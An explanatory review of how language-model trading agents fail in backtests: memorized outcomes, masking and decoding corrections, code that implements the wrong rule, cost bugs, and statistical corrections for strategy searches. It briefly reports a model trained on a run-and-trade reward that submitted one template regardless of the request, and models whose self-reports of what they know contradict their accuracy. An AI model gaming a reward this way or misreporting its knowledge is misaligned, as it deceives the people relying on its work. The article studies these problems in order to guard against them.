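Many backtests instead tell the model to treat a past date as the present. Qian and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" and asking the models to predict the following month's value. The models could label each answer as recalled or predicted.

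| Model | Claims to know, without date | Claims to know, with date | Accuracy, without date | Accuracy, with date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

GPT-5 almost stopped claiming to know the answers but got just as many right. In a backtest, those answers would count as successful forecasts.

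Zhang, Chen and Stadie found much less leakage with a similar instruction. On questions resolved before the cutoff, later information accounted for only 1–5% of the influence on the model's answers. They measured this from the model's written explanation, so they could miss a memory that affected the answer but didn't appear in the text. The accuracy figures from Qian and colleagues don't have this limitation.

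A model's own reports of what it can recall are also unreliable. When asked to recall the facts, GPT-5 reported knowing 38% of them, but it answered 76% of the scored questions correctly. It answered that it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the exact figure, $55.51, from four options. Even if a researcher keeps only the facts that GPT-5 reports not knowing, it answers 75% of those from within its knowledge period correctly, compared with 33% of those from afterwards.

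Other models err in the opposite direction. Llama-3.3-70B's responses still indicated knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. A researcher who relied on those responses would discard uncontaminated data.

### Models trained only on earlier text

A model whose training text stops in January 2020 can't have memorized what happened in 2021. Benhenda tested three commercial models of this kind, called Pitinf, in the same two periods. The largest beat holding the shares by 6.0 points in 2021 and 7.3 in 2024, while the smallest roughly matched holding in both. None of the three showed the sharp fall that the ordinary models did.

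One would expect this pattern if memory caused the falls, and it makes Benhenda's case stronger than the comparison of periods alone. It is weaker evidence that the largest model can pick shares, because buying recent winners beat holding by 8.0 and 5.8 points, and someone choosing five technology companies for a test in 2026 already knows that they prospered.

Models with strict cutoffs are also expensive to train, and the public ones are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their accuracy was close to chance before and after their cutoffs. The models may be free of later knowledge, but this test could not show it because they retained too little of the earlier facts. Such weak models may also trade poorly for other reasons.

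### Hiding names and dates

Another approach keeps the ordinary model but removes cues that might trigger its memory. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a test on shares in the CSI300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. They replaced each company's name with a code and each date with a day number. When an agent asked a tool for data, the program converted the code to the company's real name, fetched the data, and hid the name again before returning it. Returns and other measures stayed the same.

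To test the masking, the researchers asked ten models to identify the company and date in 200 masked examples. The best model named the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

Masking company names changed how the agents explained their trades. With real names visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash justified buying one stock by calling the company a "liquor leader", although its data contained only prices and trading volumes. With names hidden, it cited recent returns and volatility. In a version without market data, it traded only when it was given real names, otherwise staying in cash.

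The agent drew on its memories for reasons to trade, but they had little effect on its profits. When it could look up market data, its median return over ten short periods was −2.11% with names and −1.83% without.

Masking is harder when an agent reads the news, because a description of a product can identify its maker. Even without dates, a model might recognise the period from a familiar market pattern, such as the US market's loss of a third of its value in 23 trading days in 2020. Masking also removes information that a trader could legitimately have used, such as what a company sells.

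### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, a method from Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tries to reduce the influence of memory while the model writes its answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD calculates the scores twice. One calculation uses the financial data. The other leaves the data out and uses a prompt designed to make the model recall what happened to that company after that date. FinCAD then combines them:

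adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α is the strength of the correction, not the investment return of the same name. Suppose "buy" scores 1.0 higher than "sell" with the data and 2.0 higher from memory. If these are the only two options, the uncorrected probability of buying is 73%. With α at 0.5, the difference becomes 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 62%. With α at 1, it falls to 50%.

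The method sets α separately for each company and date. It increases the correction when the model is more confident about a date than it usually is about that company, and when the model's confidence varies a lot between dates. If a model always predicts that Nvidia will rise, that reflects a general view of the company, which the method tries not to correct.

Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD on five large US companies. With Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the final portfolio value in 2010–2020 by 45% on average. In 2025, after the cutoff, it left three of the five results unchanged and slightly improved the other two. Across eleven models, FinCAD also made rankings from the earlier period a better guide to rankings in 2025, raising the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.85. Masking names lowered the correlation to 0.55, and a stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48.

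It is less clear that the lost profits came from memory. On Nvidia, Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1.09 million without the FinCAD correction and $237,000 with it. Holding the share would have produced $1.38 million. In the ten uncorrected tests reported for Qwen2.5-14B and another model, Phi-4, the agent beat holding the share only twice. FinCAD may have removed remembered outcomes, or it may have made the agents hold smaller positions in shares that rose enormously. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they have no known correct answer to check the correction against.

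The correction also changed results where the models had nothing to remember. For two smaller companies in 2025, it moved final values by 10% to 16%, mostly upwards. It requires access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Detecting memory statistically

Gao, Jiang and Yan don't try to remove the memory. They test whether it contributes to a set of forecasts. For each company and date, they ask a question like the one about Kodak and add the probabilities of "up" and "down". They call the total Lookahead Propensity, or LAP. A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". They then estimate:

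actual return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP) + noise

A positive d means the forecasts work better where the model seems to have memorized the outcome, which suggests contamination. When Llama-3.3-70B read news headlines, a forecast one step more favorable went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. That figure rose by 0.067 points, or about a third, where LAP was one standard deviation higher. In a second test, which predicted companies' investment spending from their earnings calls, the increase was about 12%.

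LAP measures whether a model commits to an answer, regardless of whether the answer is right. This matters especially for Llama-3.3-70B, because Qian and colleagues found that it continued to claim knowledge long after it had stopped being accurate. But Gao and colleagues show that the direction it recalled predicted returns within the training period, so at least some of the memories were real. Famous events could also produce a positive d without any leak if their headlines are easier to interpret.

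In 2024, after the cutoff, the extra effect was no longer statistically significant. That fits the memory explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because LAP was close to zero for almost every company by then, which left little variation for estimating d.

### Masked agents that still beat the index

Some agents made good returns without relying on their memories. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, ten models traded Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden. The CSI300 index rose 36.9%, and five of the models beat it. The researchers divided each agent's return into the parts that came from the market as a whole, from investment styles such as buying recent winners, and from choosing particular shares.

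| Model | Total return | Market | Styles | Share selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 |

The last three columns don't add up to the total because they are averages over several runs, while the total is a median. The other five models returned between −24.2% and +21.9%, and share selection lowered their returns by 14 to 78 points.

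These results are evidence against the idea that agents make money only by remembering the answers, because the disguise worked well, the period lasted more than two years, and the winning margins were large. But only Claude Opus 4.7 gained anything from choosing individual shares, and its gain was close to zero. The successful agents earned their extra returns mainly from investment styles that did well at the time.

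All ten models earned money from their choice of styles, including those that lost money overall. This suggests a shared tendency more than individual judgement, though choosing those styles could still be a skill, since nobody told the agents which ones to favour. Masking also can't remove a general assumption that recent winners keep rising, even if a model learned it partly from accounts of the test years. Forecasting programs with no language model did equally well. Zhu and colleagues list eight in their main comparison, all trained on data from before 2024. Six of them beat the index, and the best returned 86.6%.

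## Code that runs but tests a different strategy

Hiding company names and testing after the knowledge cutoff don't help if the code implements a different strategy from the intended one. In 2026, *Guardrails Make the Researcher*, from the online trading-strategy encyclopedia Quantpedia, described several such mistakes. In Quantpedia's experiment, an agent tried to replicate nine published stock-market anomalies, patterns in share returns that seem to offer unusual profits.

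### Nine published anomalies

People chose the papers, the test periods, the cost assumptions and the standard for success before they saw any results. The agent read the papers, wrote the code, ran the backtests and drafted the article. The data covered 1998 to 2025 and included about 31,000 delisted ticker symbols and 30,000 active ones, so a strategy could buy companies that later failed.

Three of the nine anomalies had an alpha more than two standard errors above zero over the full period. One also passed a stricter threshold of three, which some researchers recommend because the field has tested so many anomalies. In the held-out years, 2023–2025, none passed even the lower threshold. But three years is a short test, and the market was hard to beat in that period because a few very large companies led it.

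The agent made its clearest mistakes on a paper whose strategy buys shares that have fallen at least 50% relative to the market over the previous 500 trading days. The agent instead built a momentum strategy, which buys recent winners. It also excluded shares priced below $5, a limit it took from another study, although the paper's limit was $0.50. Many shares that have fallen so far cost less than $5, so the filter would have removed much of what the strategy was designed to buy.

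Neither mistake produces an error message. Python stops when it can't carry out an instruction, such as reading a column that doesn't exist. But it can sort shares in either order and accept 5 in place of 0.5, so the faulty code still makes plausible trades and returns a Sharpe ratio.

Reviewing the code may not help either, because the review compared the code with a specification the agent had written from each paper. If the specification wrongly calls for buying recent winners, code that buys them will pass the review.

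Quantpedia responded by making the agent quote the paper's rules on which shares to consider, how to rank them and which to exclude before running any backtest. A check compares the specification with these quotations. A $5 filter is easy to spot next to a quotation that gives $0.50, while a paraphrase could repeat the original misunderstanding. Quantpedia does not report how many errors this step has caught.

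A subtler error produced the study's only apparent success. One paper's strategy trades only shares far below their 52-week highs. It buys those that fell over the past month and bets against those that rose, giving larger companies more weight. The agent instead bought shares near their highs that had fallen, bet against shares far from their highs that had risen, and weighted them all equally. Its version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.95 in the held-out years. When Quantpedia rebuilt the strategy as the paper describes it, the alpha was insignificant before 2023 and significantly negative afterwards.

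Testing on held-out years had not exposed this mistake, because a rule coded incorrectly can happen to do well in those years too. The unintended strategy might have some merit, but the published research would not be evidence for it.

Code can also apply the right rule to the wrong column of data. Another paper examined whether low-priced shares do better. Data providers usually adjust old prices for later share splits, so a share that cost $100 in 2010 and later split ten for one appears in the 2010 data at $10. Companies tend to split their shares after a large rise, so a low adjusted price is a sign that the share later rose. Money invested in the strategy grew about 500-fold on adjusted prices, but nearly all of it was lost when the test used the prices investors saw at the time.

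### Running, meeting the request and proving it

Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, measured how often agents build the requested strategy. Their benchmark, FinRelBench, contains 97 tasks with explicit trading rules for mainland Chinese shares. To pass, an agent's code must prepare its data, run to completion and meet every stated requirement, and the execution records must show that it met them.

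Two language models judge the code and records against a checklist, and a third settles disagreements that matter to the result. Mao and colleagues first tested this panel on 17 prepared cases, 13 of them with planted defects, and it reached the expected verdicts on the main checks.

Execution records matter because some rules apply only occasionally. In one task, the strategy had to hold cash whenever no share passed its filters. The code contained this rule, but the records didn't identify a day when every share had failed. The task counted as a failure because there was no evidence that the rule worked.

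Mao and colleagues also built QuantHarness, a system that guides an agent through the work. The agent writes a specification before any code and confirms that the data it needs exists. To change the trading rule later, it must change the specification first. A separate program limits the tools available at each stage and checks that the final code is the version the reviewer approved. This check caught all 14 swaps in a test that replaced the code after approval.

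QuantHarness passed 90.72% of the tasks, compared with 74.23% to 84.54% for four general coding agents. All five systems used GPT-5.5.

| System | Passed | Failed to run | Requirement unmet or unverifiable | Only execution evidence missing | Assessment incomplete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QuantHarness | 88 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| SWE-agent | 82 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Codex CLI | 79 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
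| Aider | 77 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenHands | 72 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Aider's code ran on 92 tasks, but on 10 of those it broke a requirement or the judges couldn't confirm that it had met one. Such faults can be too small to notice from the total return. In one Codex CLI strategy, an extra condition gave a score of zero, which meant "exit", to 140 of the 54,161 records where the strategy should have kept its position.

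The results suggest that writing the rule down first helps, but they don't establish how much. Each system's score comes from one attempt per task, and QuantHarness led SWE-agent by only six tasks, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. Mao and colleagues also designed the benchmark and the winning system.

### Errors of timing and errors of logic

In *ALPHAQT-BENCH*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often generated code has look-ahead bias, meaning that it uses data from the future. Twelve models wrote functions for 270 tasks, such as calculating a share's volatility over 20 days. The researchers reran each function on shortened price histories to detect the bias, then compared the output of those that passed with expert-checked solutions.

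For four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, every function that ran passed the timing test. The worst model on this test, Qwen2.5-7B, used future data on 4.9% of tasks. Every model more often wrote code that ran and passed the timing test but calculated the wrong thing, which happened on 5.5% to 24.8% of tasks, depending on the model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

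Some of the logic errors came from attempts to avoid look-ahead bias. When asked for the share of rising days in the latest 20, Llama-3.1-70B moved the data back by a day to avoid using future data, although the task called for the current window. An error like this would usually delay a signal and make it less profitable.

Whole strategies are harder to write than single functions. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 400 descriptions of strategies to program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 75.8% at the first attempt and 97.5% when it could use error messages to revise its code. Across the models, a language-model judge rejected 2.7% of first attempts for implementing the wrong strategy. After up to ten attempts, the share rejected for this reason was 5.6%, probably because much more of the code ran well enough to reach the judge.

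Rewarding code merely for running and placing trades can make this problem worse. When Khoroshilov and colleagues trained a model on that reward, it learned to submit the same working template whatever the request. Adding the judge's verdict to the reward stopped this behavior.

### Bugs that inflate profit without using the future

A backtest can include trades that no trader could have made, such as buying at the day's low or buying more shares than were sold. In their tests of FinCAD, Li and colleagues limited each order to 1% of the stock's recent average daily trading volume.

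*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) measured the effect of such assumptions by replaying the same recorded decisions through two simulators. One filled every order immediately. The other delayed orders, limited their size and charged more for large ones. The stricter rules cut the return by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the 16.4% earned with immediate fills. The test used an artificial market that rose for 24 days, so the size of the effect may differ in other markets.

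Another easy mistake is to charge trading costs on purchases but not on sales. A strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every month, at 0.10% per purchase and per sale, should pay about 2.4% a year, but with this bug it pays only 1.2%. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) audited 91 papers on language-model trading and found that half of the trading tests deducted no costs at all.

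The fault may be in the backtesting library, where the agent has little reason to look. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) found that a default setting in the popular library Backtrader divides the commission rate by 100, so a rate of 0.15% becomes 0.0015%. Another library, NautilusTrader, charged commissions twice. It also stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without reporting a problem.

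Missing prices can hide large losses. Suppose a share doesn't trade on Tuesday or Wednesday. A program that divides each day's close by the previous one can't calculate a return for Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and a careless repair sets all three to zero:

| Day | Close | Actual return since last close | Program's return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | $10.00 | – | – |
| Tuesday | none | – | 0% |
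| Wednesday | none | – | 0% |
| Thursday | $6.00 | −40% | 0% |
| Friday | $6.30 | +5% | +5% |
| Monday to Friday | | −37% | +5% |

The backtest shows a gain of 5% on a share that lost 37%. If the share had reopened at $14.00, the same bug would have hidden a gain of 40%.

Quantpedia's agent had a related problem. One small company's share price stayed frozen for weeks while trading was halted, and then a corrupt price appeared in the data. The strategy favoured low-volatility shares, so the frozen price made this one look suitable. The error gave the whole portfolio a 76% gain in one month and raised its growth over 27 years from about 16-fold to 38-fold. Screening out stale prices and giving larger companies more weight reduced that month's gain to 0.1%.

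Repairs can also change the rule. If a strategy never trades because its entry condition is too strict, an agent can make it trade by loosening the condition, but the new version's profit is not evidence for the original idea.

Yin and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. The results were identical without trading costs, but total returns differed by up to 3.71% when costs were included, so a second program is a good check on costs. Similarly, in *BacktestBench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two experts write the scoring code independently and accepted it only when their outputs matched exactly. But a second program would not reveal the mistake in the momentum rule, because both programs would apply the same rule.

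Quantpedia's agent also reviews the list of trades without looking at the code. This review exposed a strategy that had bought nothing in its first year because its yearly update skipped the starting date.

Agents can make mistakes in such reviews too. In *Backtrader-Bench*, Zhao and Raissi (2026) asked agents questions about backtests that the agents could run themselves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each answered 27 of 30 questions correctly, and all their errors were on the hardest ten. In a second experiment by Xue, language-model reviewers were usually less likely to report a particular fault when the record also contained another.

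### Why the loop keeps flattering bugs

Bugs that raise the measured Sharpe ratio need not be more common than bugs that lower it. Ignoring luck, suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a strategy. Twenty would truly raise its Sharpe ratio by 0.1, and the other 80 would lower it by 0.1. In each group, one change in ten has a bug that adds 0.3 to the measured ratio, and another one in ten has a bug that subtracts 0.3. The loop tests each change separately and keeps those that raise the measured ratio.

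| True effect | Bug | Number of changes | Measured effect | Loop's decision |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| +0.1 | none | 16 | +0.1 | keep |
| +0.1 | flattering | 2 | +0.4 | keep |
| +0.1 | harmful | 2 | −0.2 | discard |
| −0.1 | none | 64 | −0.1 | discard |
| −0.1 | flattering | 8 | +0.2 | keep |
| −0.1 | harmful | 8 | −0.4 | discard |

Across all 100 changes, the bugs' effects on the measured gain cancel out. But of the 26 changes the loop keeps, 10 contain a bug that raises the measured gain and none contains a bug that lowers it. The 26 have an average measured gain of 0.15, about four times their true average of 0.04, and eight of them make the strategy worse. If the loop kept only the highest-scoring change, that change would contain a bug.

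Debugging adds to the imbalance. An agent has a reason to investigate code that crashes, never trades or loses money, but not code that scores well, so it tends to repair the bugs that hurt its results.

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) let nine models revise strategies using results from 2022–2023, then tested the final versions on 2024. Most of the improvement on 2022–2023 came from repairing a weak first attempt. Revised strategies scored an average of 10.4 points out of 100 higher than strategies written in one attempt on 2022–2023, but only 5.7 points higher on 2024. Overfitting alone could explain the smaller gain on 2024, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of bugs.

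Held-out data catches some bugs that inflate profits but not others. A program that sorts shares in the wrong order may profit by chance in one period and lose in the next. A program that omits trading costs on sales will look too profitable in both periods, but its trade log will show sales with no cost.

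## A search over one hundred strategies, corrected for its own size

The best of many strategies tends to have benefited from luck, even when its code is correct and uses only past data. Anyone who knows how many strategies a search tried can estimate how much luck to expect.

### The best of many worthless strategies

A strategy with no edge has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best measured ratio among N such strategies, assuming their returns are independent:

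expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. A standard normal variable falls below Z(p) with probability p, so Z(0.99) is about 2.33.

For 100 strategies, the part in square brackets is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The luckiest of 100 worthless strategies therefore tends to have a Sharpe ratio about two and a half standard errors above zero. With five years of data, that is 2.53 ÷ √5, or 1.13.

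| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | Expected best, 5 years | Expected best, 20 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

The early trials inflate the best result the most. With five years of data, luck alone gives the best of 45 independent trials an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of 1, and going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only about 0.3.

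Bailey and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 1,000 daily prices generated from a random walk, so no trading rule could have an edge. They tested 8,800 monthly rules that differed in entry day, holding period, the size of loss that closed the position, and whether the position was a bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule, which was to enter on the eleventh business day of each month and hold for four days, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that did not account for the search gave less than a 1% chance that the true ratio was below zero.

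By the formula, the best of 8,800 independent rules should reach about 1.9. But many of the rules overlap. Holding for four days from the eleventh, for example, is almost the same rule as holding for five, so the search made far fewer than 8,800 independent trials. A best result of 1.27 is roughly what 100 independent rules would produce.

### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this arithmetic into a test for the winner of a search. The test also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It starts with a threshold:

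SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

The bracket is the same as before. But √V, the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios found in the search, replaces 1/√y. The test then measures how far the winner is above the threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

- DSR is the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, a score between 0 and 1.
- SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio per day, before annualising.
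- SR₀ is the threshold, also per day.
- N is the number of independent trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios.
- T is the number of daily returns.
- skew is the skewness of the returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains.
- kurt is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are more common.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

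The score is 0.5 when the winner matches the threshold. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, require a score above 0.95 to reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that a strategy has no edge. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a trade that bets on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated score of 0.42, so it did slightly worse than expected from luck alone.

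### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different check asks whether the strategies that win on one part of the data go on to beat the others elsewhere. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, apply it to the daily returns of every trial:

1. Cut the history into 16 blocks of equal length.
2. Take eight of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
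3. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.
5. Count how often the winner ranked in the bottom half.

The share counted in the last step is the probability of backtest overfitting. A winner that ranks 90th from the bottom among 102 strategies has a relative rank ω of 90/103, or 0.87. The program converts this to ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is 1.9 here. The result is negative for any rank below the middle.

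If past performance did not predict later performance, the winner would land in the bottom half about half the time. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the probability of landing there is above 0.05.

The overfitting probability was 0.55 for the 8,800 rules on random prices. The researchers then repeated the search on prices with a real pattern, in which the first five days of each month had higher average returns. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.27 on random prices to 1.54, but the overfitting probability fell to 0.13. The overfitting probability distinguished the two cases much better than the Sharpe ratio did, although 0.13 would still fail the 0.05 standard.

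### One hundred strategies from GPT-4.1

Both methods need a full list of trials, which is seldom available. According to López de Prado and Lewis, researchers commonly hide their trials or fail to track them, for reasons that range from negligence to fraud. Software can keep the list for an agent. In Gencay's system, every candidate must pass through one program to get a backtest, and that program records the candidate.

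The agent used GPT-4.1 and assembled strategies from approved features without writing code. For each attempt, it received one of twenty hints, such as momentum or low volatility, and built a new strategy. It drew on 453 large US companies but could trade only the 200 with the highest recent trading volume in dollars. The backtest charged for commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of large orders on the price, and borrowing shares to bet against them. The agent saw results for the design period, 2017–2021, while Gencay held out 2022–2025.

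The agent proposed 100 strategies, of which 99 were valid. Including the other strategies in the experiment, there were 102 trials. The best strategy was a bet that recent price moves would reverse. It ranked shares monthly by unusual trading volume and by the relative strength index (RSI), a common measure of how strongly a price has been rising or falling.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Deflated score | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Total return, 2022–2025 |
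|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's best | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Holding all shares equally | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +51.5% |
| Random weights | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −1.0% |
| Simple momentum | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −1.6% |

The threshold Sharpe ratio for this search was 1.21. The agent's best strategy exceeded it by 0.48, and multiplying that excess by √5, for the five years of data, gives 1.07. Φ(1.07) is 0.86, the reported score. Skewness and kurtosis make almost no difference here. To reach 0.95, the strategy would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95. If it had been the only strategy anyone tried, the threshold would have been zero and the score above 0.999.

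The strategy made almost nothing in the four held-out years. The 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14, which is too wide to tell whether the strategy had a useful edge or none.

Simply holding shares scored low because the program compared those strategies with the agent's threshold, even though nobody found them by searching. In another experiment, with only nine trials on the list, holding all the shares equally scored 0.97 on the same returns. Gencay notes that without any correction for the search, the two passive strategies score 0.99 and 0.98. A deflated score therefore depends on the search as well as the strategy, and it means little without the list of trials.

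### A second model, repeated runs and other assets

Gencay repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, which made 80 valid proposals and tried 39 different combinations of features, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design period and lost 29% in the held-out years. The deflated score of 0.18 and the overfitting probability of 0.51 were both clear warnings.

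Five shorter runs with GPT-4.1, each with 18 trials, are harder to interpret. All five ended with volatility breakout strategies, which trade after unusually large price moves. These strategies had deflated scores of only 0.15 to 0.29, but they gained 26% to 33% in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, and did much better than the strategy that had scored 0.86.

One reason may be market exposure, since holding all the shares equally had a similar Sharpe ratio and earned more. Three of the five runs also produced nearly identical strategies, so they don't count as five separate confirmations. But the comparison is a reason not to read the deflated score as a forecast. The score measures the strength of the evidence from the design period, and a strategy with weak evidence can still make money.

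Strategies from the finance literature did no better than the agent's on these shares. Momentum, short-term reversal and low volatility all scored 0.25 or less. Halving or doubling the trading costs didn't make them perform well.

Gencay therefore moved to a setting where simple strategies have a better record, using 39 exchange-traded funds that cover shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin. The design period was 2007–2016, and the held-out period was 2017–2025. A strategy counted as certified if the confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio lay entirely above zero.

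| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2007–2016 | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2025 | 95% interval, 2017–2025 | Certified |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 | yes |
| Holding all 39 funds equally | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 | yes |
| Following each fund's trend | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 | no |
| Agent's best | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 | no |

The agent's search had an overfitting probability of 0.80, calculated from the design period alone, and its best strategy went on to lose 21%.

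Gencay takes the two certified strategies as proof that the method doesn't reject everything. But they are an easy test, because both simply hold assets through nine years in which markets rose strongly. A harder test would be to plant an active strategy with a known, moderate edge among the agent's candidates and measure how often the method accepts it. Without such a test, nobody knows how many good strategies the method rejects.

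### Why statistical correction misses a leak

Gencay's planted signal, which contained the next day's return, had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and a deflated score of 1.00.

The correction tests whether a result is too high to be the luckiest of N honest attempts. A ratio of 34.7 passes easily, since even a million trials with the same spread of results as GPT-4.1's search would raise the threshold only to about 2.3. The formula has no input for where the data came from, so it can't distinguish a real edge from profits made by using tomorrow's prices.

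The overfitting probability has the same limitation, because a strategy that uses the next day's return will beat the others on any eight blocks and on the remaining eight. Bailey and colleagues state that their method does not check whether a backtest is correct, and they give unavailable data and wrong trading costs as examples of errors it would miss.

Gencay made the leak extreme on purpose, and anyone would question a Sharpe ratio of 35. A leak that lifts a strategy to 2.5 would arouse less suspicion and still easily pass a threshold of 1.21. A strict threshold can even raise the share of faulty strategies among those that pass, because real edges seldom produce Sharpe ratios above 2, while leaks and bugs often do. Most strategies that pass a very high threshold are therefore errors. It makes sense to test for leaks first and correct for luck afterwards. In Gencay's system, the agent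 can't select the leaky feature.

### Why the overfitting probability was only 0.01

GPT-4.1's search of 102 trials had an overfitting probability of 0.01, well under the 0.05 needed to pass. Its best strategy then made 4.7% in four years.

The check compares strategies with one another and doesn't test whether any of them makes money. Suppose trading costs make 99 strategies lose 10% a year and one breaks even. For nearly every set of eight blocks, the one that breaks even will rank first both on those blocks and on the remaining ones. The overfitting probability will then be close to zero, even though the strategy earns nothing. Most of GPT-4.1's candidates lost money, so the winner didn't have to be very good to stay in the top half.

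Bailey and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of overfitting together with how often the winning strategy loses money on the half of the data not used to select it. Such losses can be frequent even when the probability of overfitting is near zero. They also warn that adding trials that are bound to fail makes the winner look more reliable than it is.

Both halves of every split also came from 2017–2021. If the market changed after 2021, no rearrangement of the earlier years could reveal it.

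The check is also harder to apply to many agents because each attempt builds on the last, as in freeCodeCamp's loop. In such cases, Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each search, not the intermediate steps. An agent that runs a single loop then has only one strategy to include and no others to rank it against. The method is better suited to Gencay's agent, which composed a new strategy each time.

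### How many trials really took place

The formula requires the number of independent trials, but agents often try the same idea many times with small changes. A momentum rule based on 120 days and another based on 126 will hold almost the same shares. Counting them as two independent trials makes the correction too large.

López de Prado and Lewis estimate N by grouping strategies that behave alike. They calculate the correlation ρ between the returns of every pair and convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for identical strategies, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A program then tries different numbers of groups and keeps the division that best places each strategy close to its own group and far from the nearest other group. N is the number of groups in that division.

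In a follow-up paper, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gencay, 2026), searches of about a hundred trials contained only 6 to 8 effectively independent streams of returns. GPT-4.1's original search had 102 trials but used only 22 combinations of features. If the spread of Sharpe ratios stays the same, the choice of N changes the verdict on its best strategy:

| Independent trials assumed | Threshold | Deflated score |
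|---:|---:|---:|
| 102 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

These figures are rough, since grouping the trials would also change the spread. But they show that the strategy failed only because Gencay counted every trial in full, including near-copies, which Gencay acknowledges makes the test harder for the agent. With about 25 independent trials or fewer, the strategy would have passed, and its held-out Sharpe ratio would still have been 0.18.

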